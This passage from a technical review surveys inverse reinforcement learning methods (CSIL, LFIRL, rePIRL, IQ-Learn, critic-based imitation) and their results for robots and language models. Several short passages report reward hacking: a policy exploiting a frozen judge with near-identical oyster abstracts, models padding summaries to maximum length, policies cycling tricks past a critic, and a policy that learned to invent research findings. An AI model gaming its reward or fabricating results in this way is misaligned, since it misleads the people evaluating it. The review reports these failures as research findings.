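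*A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) uses the environment's dynamics in the second step instead of the first. The method can train any classifier that scores each action, and it treats the scores as a Q-function. Solving the Bellman equation for the reward then gives Q(s,a) minus γ times the highest score in the next state, as *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* explains. A regression on these values extends the reward to other states and actions. The expert is again provably near-optimal for the resulting reward, and the method compared well with existing ones on the highway task and on a standard problem in which a weak car must climb out of a valley. But adding the same amount to every score in a state doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so the scores determine the reward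 only up to shaping.

A reward recovered in this way must still be used in reinforcement learning to get a policy, while the classifier is already a policy. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) therefore asked when estimating a reward is worth the effort. One possible reason to estimate one is that the environment may change. Another, given in CSIL, is that a reward can help correct a cloned policy's mistakes in unfamiliar states.

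### CSIL: the cloned policy as a reward

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, clone the expert first and then use the clone to define the reward. Their method, CSIL, has three steps:

1. Fit a policy π_c to the demonstrations, in such a way that it chooses at random in states unlike any in the data.
2. Fix the reward as r(s,a) = α( log π_c(a|s) − log u(a|s) ), where u is the policy that chooses uniformly at random.
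3. Improve π_c by reinforcement learning on this reward, with an entropy weight β smaller than α.

Apart from a constant, this is again the reward log π, which only restates a policy. It is useful here because the clone is imperfect and the reward differs between familiar and unfamiliar states. Suppose each junction offers two turns, α is 1, and at familiar junctions the clone takes the recorded turn 90% of the time. That turn earns log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and the other earns −1.61. At a junction that no recording covers, the clone picks at random and both turns earn 0. A lost driver can therefore earn more by getting back to familiar roads.

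The smaller entropy weight makes the driver want to return to familiar streets. Suppose one turn from the unfamiliar street leads to a familiar junction, where the driver makes one last choice, and the other leaves the driver lost, which has a value of 0. Suppose also that the entropy bonus is zero for a random choice and negative for anything less random. With an entropy weight of β = 1, the familiar junction has a value of log(0.5 · 1.8 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0, the same as being lost, so the driver turns at random, just as the clone did. At β = 0.1, the junction has a value of 0.52, and the driver turns towards it 99% of the time.

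Watson and colleagues found that this kind of entropy bonus made the policy diverge during the third step, so they penalise distance from the clone instead. They also train the critic on the demonstrations before the policy starts to change. The policy, reward and critic are then consistent with each other from the start, which avoids the early collapse of cloned policies in adversarial imitation. When they started IQ-Learn from a cloned policy, the policy quickly unlearned the expert's behaviour because IQ-Learn's initial reward was random.

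The first step is difficult because an ordinary neural network can assign high probability to extreme actions in states outside its training data, and CSIL's reward for those actions would then be wrongly high. Watson and colleagues use a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, so that the policy acts approximately at random in states far from the data. Because the approximation leaves some false rewards, they also suggest refining the reward adversarially with data from the learner. This brings back the alternation between reward fitting and policy training, but it starts from a reward and a policy that are already consistent with each other.

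### How far CSIL depends on the clone

In a small environment with one goal and one forbidden state, nearly every method matched the expert under the original dynamics. When Watson and colleagues added a random "wind" after training, the expert scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044 and GAIL 0.043, while cloning and IQ-Learn both fell to 0.002. On simulated walking robots, CSIL came close to the best competing method. On controlling a robotic hand, it beat the adversarial methods and matched or beat cloning. These robot scores are each method's best during training, so they would not show a later decline.

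CSIL solved some complex control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the clone alone was ineffective. But when a clone trained on many demonstrations failed, as in fitting a square nut onto a peg using camera images, CSIL failed too. Watson and colleagues call this a practical limitation, because they do not know in advance which clones will give a usable reward.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improved CSIL's networks and used CSIL to fine-tune pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots. They froze pi-0.5 and cloned a much smaller policy from the same demonstrations. The robot carries out the average of the two policies' actions, and CSIL trains only the small policy. On six simulated tasks, this was the only method that never fell below pi-0.5's initial performance. It raised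 the success rate on Threading, a precise insertion task, from 14% to 92% and reached at least 90% on five tasks, but made little progress on the sixth, a long assembly task. A real robot learned to push a cube along a marked track almost perfectly in about 28 minutes of practice, whereas giving pi-0.5 the same amount of extra demonstration data brought it to only about 50%.

The competing methods received a reward of −1 per step until they succeeded. CSIL also had some information about success, because episodes ended when the robot completed the task. However, one competitor used the same small policy, cloning and initial data as CSIL. It differed only in its reward and in having no penalty for deviating from the cloned policy. Its performance dropped early in training, so CSIL's reward, its penalty or both made a difference. Scherer and colleagues warn that CSIL also reinforces flaws in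 the demonstrations, such as hesitation.

### LFIRL, stage by stage

CSIL still trains a policy on its reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, three of whom also worked on PIRO, recover a reward without any reinforcement learning. Their method, LFIRL, fits a series of networks, each to the frozen outputs of earlier ones:

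1. Train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations.
2. Fit a Q-function whose gradients match those of the diffusion policy.
3. Fit a value function V to that Q-function.
4. Fit an offset b(s) for each state, add it to Q, and fit V again.
5. Fit a reward network to Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To train one, researchers add noise to the expert's actions and fit a network that predicts the noise. Its prediction also shows how to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. With the sign reversed and divided by the noise's standard deviation, the predicted noise estimates the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the action. If the expert is soft-optimal, log π = (Q − V)/α, and V does not depend on the action, so

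```
∇ₐ log π_E(a|s) = ∇ₐ Q(s,a) / α
```

This signal for the second stage requires continuous actions, such as speeds or joint torques. Suppose the expert's speed on the ring road follows a normal distribution with a mean of 80 km/h and a standard deviation of 5 km/h. The gradient of the log-probability at speed a is −(a − 80)/25, which is −0.4 at 90 km/h. With α = 1, integrating the gradient from 80 to 90 gives a Q that is 2 lower at 90 than at 80. The gradient doesn't determine the value of Q at 80, which could be 5 or 500.

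Chen and colleagues add a second term to the Q-function's loss, which pushes the Q-value of each recorded action above those of slightly altered versions of it by a margin. This term can contradict the first, the gradient term. If one recorded speed is 85 km/h, the margin term pushes Q to be higher at 85 than at 84, while the gradient correctly implies the opposite. The proof that the second stage recovers Q up to an offset covers only the gradient term.

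For the third stage, V is the number that makes exp((Q − V)/α) average to 1 over the actions of a reference policy, which is usually uniform. The algorithm finds V by minimising the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q − V)/α. This loss is convex and avoids an integral over all actions. The whole procedure runs on fixed data, namely the demonstrations and trajectories collected beforehand with the reference policy.

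### Which assumption sets the offset

Any offset b(s) gives a reward under which the expert is soft-optimal, since changing b only adds a shaping term. The Bellman equation therefore can't determine b, so LFIRL needs two further assumptions. It assumes that the reward is zero in absorbing states, which fixes Q at the end of an episode. It also assumes that the reward is small, so the fourth stage chooses the b that minimises the average squared reward over the recorded transitions, plus a small penalty on b.

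The earlier example with a tunnel and a bridge, where the expert takes the ring road on 73% of trips, shows what this second assumption does. Choosing the offsets that minimise the average squared reward over the expert's trips, without the extra penalty on b, gives

| | Ring road | Centre | Tunnel | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Smallest squared reward | 0.19 | −0.54 | 0.27 | −3.73 |

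The recovered reward is now close to zero for the expert's usual choices and strongly negative for the rare mistake of taking the bridge. A policy trained on it in the same environment behaves exactly like the expert. But suppose roadworks send ring-road drivers straight to work, so that they skip the second junction and receive no further reward. The driver should then take the ring road on just 5% of trips under the true reward, but takes it on 68% under the recovered reward, only slightly better than the 73% under IQ-Learn's reward.

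Knowledge about the reward can fix the offset properly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* requires the user to specify, for every state, either the reward of one action or a weighted average of the rewards over actions. The method then estimates the expert's policy, solves one linear equation for a Q-function, and computes the only reward that satisfies the condition. In the example, knowing that the centre is worth 3 and the bridge 0 is enough to recover 0 for the ring road and 4 for the tunnel. Economists often use a "do nothing" option with a known payoff for this purpose.

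In LFIRL's experiments, leaving out the offset lowered performance on every task, which Chen and colleagues take as support for their calibration. But the experiments did not change the dynamics, and in an unchanged environment the offset should not affect the optimal policy. More likely, performance dropped because large, arbitrary offsets make the reward harder for a network to fit, and because the last stage clips extreme rewards, after which the shaping terms no longer cancel. The ablation therefore shows that the offset helps training, but not that it is the right one for a new environment.

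### Reward quality and training time

Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL on three mazes, a simulated kitchen with four subtasks, a robotic hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They compared it with eight methods, including AIRL, IQ-Learn and ML-IRL but not PIRO or CSIL. In the mazes and the kitchen, they froze each reward and trained a new policy on it, and LFIRL was best or close to best in most cases. For the pen and Push-T, they only checked whether the reward separated good trajectories from bad ones, which is an easier test.

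A good ranking did not always mean a good policy. In a separate test of LFIRL's settings, its default version reached the goal in 98% of attempts in the smallest maze, but only 39% in the medium maze and 31% in the large one, despite 2,000 demonstrations for each.

LFIRL's rewards also resembled the true ones more closely than the other methods' rewards did. Averaged over the six tasks, their rank correlation with the true reward was 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the next best method and 0.64 for IQ-Learn. The ordinary correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL, the next best. Shaping can change these correlations, so the results suggest that the preference for small rewards suits these tasks better than the tunnel example.

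The table gives training times in hours:

| Task | Fastest competitor | ML-IRL | LFIRL | LFIRL with a ready-made diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 9.76 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Medium maze | 2.65 | 13.80 | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| Large maze | 3.05 | 13.33 | 1.80 | 1.42 |
| Kitchen | 3.33 | 18.42 | 1.87 | 1.52 |
| Push-T | 1.57 | 9.50 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Pen | 3.79 | 18.52 | 1.71 | 1.18 |

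Chen and colleagues summarise this as LFIRL being two to three times faster than the fastest competitor. With the diffusion policy included, the exact range is 1.7 to 3.2 times. LFIRL is also 7 to 23 times faster than ML-IRL. Some of the slower competitors also work entirely from fixed data, so avoiding practice in the environment does not explain the whole gain.

LFIRL outputs only a reward, so training a policy on that reward requires running reinforcement learning afterwards. AIRL and ML-IRL produce such a policy while fitting the reward, so the comparison favours LFIRL in this respect. The times also don't show how long each method needs to reach a given quality, because all of them processed the same amount of data.

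### Errors that no later stage corrects

Each stage of LFIRL treats the previous stage's output as correct. The first source of error is the noise in the diffusion policy, which estimates gradients for the expert's actions with noise added, not for the original actions. In the speed example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 km/h doubles the variance and halves the gradient, so Q at 90 km/h appears to be only 1 lower than at 80. When Chen and colleagues increased the noise eightfold, success in the smallest maze fell from 98% to 68%. Changing the margin reduced success there even more, to 57% when they halved it and 61% when they doubled it.

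Errors can also grow between stages. The second stage trains Q near the recorded actions, but the third averages exp(Q/α) over actions from the reference policy, many of which are far from any recorded action. Suppose α = 1 and all actions in some state should have the same Q, but the network overestimates Q by 6 for 1% of them. The exponential gives those actions so much weight that V is 1.6 too high. The last stage subtracts γV(s′), so every action leading to that state gets a reward 1.6γ too low, and a policy trained on the reward will tend to avoid the state even if the expert went there. An error in b(s) is less serious because it shifts Q and V equally, which acts as shaping.

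Two further experiments are consistent with this. LFIRL did worse with only half or a quarter of the demonstrations. It also generally did worse when Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion policy with flow matching, another way to generate actions from noise, and left all later stages unchanged. They attribute this to less accurate gradients, whose errors carry through to the reward.

Later stages also provide no way to check the choice of reference policy. On three simulated robots, Chen and colleagues compared a uniform reference with a randomly initialised Gaussian one. The uniform reference scored higher on Swimmer (285 against 208) and Walker2d (4,933 against 4,722), but lower on Hopper (3,414 against 3,868). Demonstrations alone can't determine which reference to use, since an action may be common either because it is rewarding or because the reference policy already favours it.

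The reward-policy loop can correct such errors. If a faulty reward keeps the learner away from a state the expert visits, the difference in visit frequencies raises the reward there at the next update. LFIRL never runs a policy on its reward, so it has no learner visit frequencies to compare with the expert's. CSIL's optional refinement uses the learner's behaviour to correct the reward, but this brings back the alternation between reward and policy updates.

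## Language models: learning a reward from written demonstrations

A language model's environment is much simpler than a robot's. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The demonstrations are answers written by people or by a stronger model. The usual way to learn from them is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each recorded token. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a form of behavioural cloning.

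### What text makes easier

In text generation, each action appends a token to the context, so the transitions are deterministic and their probabilities do not need to be estimated. The log-likelihood therefore equals the expert's return minus the soft value of the start state, even on finite data. Because the set of tokens is finite, a program can compute the soft value exactly with a sum over tokens. Resetting the model to an expert state only requires giving it the first part of a demonstration to continue. The dynamics are also the same in every task, so a shaped reward will not fail because of a change in them.

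The search problem remains for language models because two different texts never lead to the same state. The states form a tree like the one Swamy and colleagues used to show how long a search can take. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The search is feasible because a pretrained model makes good guesses from the start, but generating text still takes time. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) measured this on T5-XL, a model with about 3 billion parameters. An ordinary fine-tuning update took 1.0 seconds, and generating a batch of answers took another 1.8 seconds.

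A policy can also learn to exploit its reward model. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write abstracts that a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, would mistake for real biomedical ones. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When they used a judge that kept training on the model's latest abstracts, the topics stayed diverse and nearly all were biomedical. The two judges also differed in other ways, so freezing may not explain the whole difference. Retraining the judge also has a drawback, because the policy is again trained on a reward that keeps changing.

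### rePIRL: guided cost learning for reasoning steps

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for every token of a model's reasoning, not just for its final answer. It uses the mathematics of guided cost learning, with answers in place of trajectories. The reward update gives each of the policy's answers τ an importance weight of exp(r_φ(τ))/π(τ), where r_φ(τ) is the answer's total reward and π(τ) is the probability that the policy writes it. The policy update maximises the learned reward plus an entropy bonus.

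In practice, the algorithm changes both updates. For each batch of 128 questions, it does the following:

1. The policy writes four answers to each question, and a program checks whether each final answer is correct.
2. The correct answers join the expert's answers, and the wrong ones serve as the policy's samples.
3. The reward model trains to lower the weighted average reward of the wrong answers and raise the average reward of the others. It uses the mean reward per token, to make the reward harder to exploit.
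4. The policy trains on the correctness of its answers plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the learned reward.

The last step uses RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question. Training runs in a single loop, and the reward model's learning rate is about 17 times lower than the policy's. The reward therefore changes slowly relative to the policy, as Zeng and colleagues' convergence theorem requires.

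The importance weights are a weak point. Wu and colleagues expect them to approach 1 as the policy improves, but that would require a policy that is soft-optimal for the learned reward, and theirs is trained mainly on correctness. Long answers make the problem worse. Suppose two wrong answers have the same total reward, one has 200 tokens and the other 300, and the policy gave each token a probability of 0.8. The longer answer is then 0.8¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the shorter one, so it gets about five billion times as much weight. The reward update may then depend on a single wrong answer. Even so, the weighted version did better on all the maths tasks than one that instead trained the policy more between reward updates.

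The expert answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four for each of 7,000 maths problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on five maths benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's answers | 20.6 | 25.7 |
| RLOO, correctness only | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 39.3 |
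| rePIRL | 33.5 | 41.6 |

PRIME also learns token rewards, but it uses the correctness of the policy's own answers instead of an expert. Fine-tuning on the expert's answers made both models worse. rePIRL beat RLOO by 1.8 points on the smaller model, but by only 0.5 points when AIME 2024 is left out. That competition has only 30 problems, of which rePIRL solved three and RLOO one. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 randomly sampled answers per problem, rePIRL led the next best method by 0.7 points on the smaller model and 1.0 on the larger. On two coding benchmarks, it beat RLOO by about 4 points with both models.

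Wu and colleagues saw unstable training in early experiments and credit the second step of the algorithm with making it steadier. If the policy's correct answers counted as negative examples, the reward model would have to penalise answers as good as the expert's, and there would be more of these as the policy improved. SQIL has the same problem when expert-like transitions with a reward of 0 fill its buffer. Without the policy's correct answers in the expert data, the smaller model's average fell from 33.5 to 31.7, the same as with no learned reward. But two AIME problems again account for most of the drop, and the score on MinervaMath rose from 27.2 to 31.6. The ablation also includes only final scores, which don't show how steady the training was. This version of the method needs an answer key as well as demonstrations, because it has to sort the policy's answers by whether they are correct.

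In a stricter test, Wu and colleagues froze the learned reward and used it to train a new policy on another set of maths problems. They gave no reward for correctness, but penalised badly formatted answers to limit how much the policy could exploit the learned reward. The new policy did about as well as one trained on correctness. The new policy started from the same base model as the first policy, so its answers were probably similar to those the reward model had already seen.

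### IQ-Learn without generating text

Wulfmeier and colleagues avoid both the alternation and the cost of generation. They rewrite IQ-Learn's objective so that fine-tuning appears as one of its terms:

```
minimise over the demonstrations:   − log π(a|s)  +  λ·( log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )²
```

The expression in brackets is the reward that the Q-function implies, so the second term is IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. A language model computes a score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. These scores serve as Q-values, and V is calculated from them. A single network therefore represents the policy, the Q-function and the reward.

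The penalty makes each token's probability depend on what can follow it. The implied reward is zero when log π(a|s) = γV(s′) − V(s), which makes a token more likely if it leads to a state with a higher value. With no reward anywhere, states with more possible continuations have higher values. Similarly, in the earlier three-route example, a driver without any reward takes the town centre twice as often as the ring road because the town centre leads to two streets. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that randomness over whole texts, rather than over single tokens, gives a better balance between quality and variety.

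They tested T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model on maths word problems, summarisation and translation. IQ-Learn usually scored slightly higher than fine-tuning, and with the T5 models its answers were clearly more varied. In English-to-German translation, fine-tuning had a test BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 32.3, while IQ-Learn scored between 33.7 and 35.7 for values of λ from 0.05 to 1. Fine-tuning overfitted on this task, so any regulariser might have provided part of IQ-Learn's advantage. In summarisation with little data, however, IQ-Learn prevented overfitting when an entropy bonus did not.

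Each update took 4% longer than in fine-tuning on the smallest T5 model and 31% longer on the largest. Adding text generated by the model itself to the training data made answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues say accuracy barely improved because a model can't delete a wrong token, so training on its own text can't teach it to return to the expert's exact text. In a small navigation task, training on the agent's own attempts raised the success rate by over 11% when the agent could undo its mistakes, and made little difference when it couldn't.

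GAIL was harder to use because it had to start from a fine-tuned model with T5 and was very difficult to stabilise with PaLM 2. A language model can end its answer at any point, so the sign of the reward matters as much as it does for a robot that can fall over. With positive rewards, models trained with GAIL often wrote summaries of the maximum length, and the quality of the summaries dropped. Adding the fine-tuning loss helped.

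The rewards that IQ-Learn recovered correlated somewhat with quality. For summaries, the total reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of overlap with the reference. The correlation was 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths, where a single wrong number can make an otherwise good answer wrong. These figures come from the version that also trains on generated text. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not train a new policy on the recovered rewards.

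### Training a critic alongside the policy

Other recent methods keep the loop and try to steady it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use one language model both as the policy and as a critic. Given an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, the critic reasons about them and then picks the expert's or declares a tie. In the maths experiments, the rewards were

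| Critic's decision | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that can't tell the answers apart would get an average reward of 0.5 by guessing, so it does better to declare a tie. Without the tie option, a policy that matched the expert would get rewards of 0 or 1 at random. The critic also needs to train on old answers. Cai and colleagues found that the policy otherwise cycled through a few tricks, returning to each one after the critic had forgotten it, so they take half of the critic's examples from a buffer of all past answers.

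Removing these parts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters had the following effect on a set of maths problems, DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 41.3% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason first | 35.9% |
| No buffer of past answers | 35.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, for comparison | 35.7% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the effect of ties is uncertain. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually judged every comparison a tie, which gives all answers the same reward and stops the policy from learning. The complete method trained steadily on maths, but a policy trained directly on correctness still reached 50.9%. In poetry writing, the rewards and the validation score oscillated even with all the safeguards,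 although the score rose overall. Cai and colleagues do not know how much of this oscillation reflects real variety among good poems.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) count some of the policy's own answers as positive examples, as Wu and colleagues do. An answer qualifies if its final result matches the expert's, so they need no separate answer key. They also add expert answers with deliberate errors to the negative examples, so that the critic can't rely on style alone. Their method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset when the critic scored only the last token. Scoring every token was less stable, and on one set of maths word problems it reduced a model's accuracy from 85.8% to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual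 tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. They also warn that a critic's accuracy can fall towards 50%, the usual sign of success in adversarial imitation, without any improvement in the policy's answers.

Bou and colleagues use a separate judge, which can be larger than the policy. The policy's reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer comes from the reference set. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whereas AIRL's reward has no limit. To keep the judge from outpacing the policy, they skip its updates when its recent accuracy is above a threshold. On a task that required combining numbers to reach a target value, the policy solved 88% of problems when trained with a judge of 32 billion parameters and 72% with one of 1.7 billion. A policy trained on correctness solved 86%, but it had fewer training steps than the one trained with the larger judge.

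Their hardest task was to write an abstract for a grant proposal from its title alone. For this task they added a buffer of past abstracts and computed the reward with a slowly moving average of the judge's weights. The judge's accuracy still fell and recovered repeatedly as the policy found new kinds of abstracts that the judge misclassified, and Bou and colleagues acknowledge that stability remains a problem. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time. This shows that the generated abstracts resembled real ones, but it isn't evidence of scientific value, because the policy had no research results to report and learned to invent preliminary findings.

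Similar methods train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one whose internal probabilities are hidden. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes its discriminator's feedback as stable and adaptive, but *SODA* (2026) notes that the student and the discriminator both need a warm-up stage first. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the learned reward depends on which of the student's answers serve as negative examples, and keeps some comparisons throughout training to stabilise it. Researchers can also avoid alternating between reward and policy training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a discriminator once, to separate a fine-tuned model's answers from those of the original model, and then used it only to choose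 the best of several answers.

### Learning from human preferences

Preference learning usually avoids the loop because its data already contain both better and worse answers. With demonstrations alone, the learner has to supply the worse answers, and these change as it improves. In preference learning, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher, with the formula T-REX uses for ranked trajectories. This requires no policy training, so researchers can finish fitting the reward model, freeze it and then train the policy. But the frozen model is reliable only for text similar to the answers people compared, and a policy trained on it for long enough can start to produce different text and exploit the model's errors. If researchers then collect comparisons of the policy's new answers and refit the reward, the procedure becomes a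 reward-policy loop, as in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. Even then, the old comparisons remain valid, because a change in the policy doesn't affect which of two answers is better. A discriminator's labels, by contrast, record only whether the expert or the policy wrote each answer, so they contain less and less information about quality as the policy approaches the expert.
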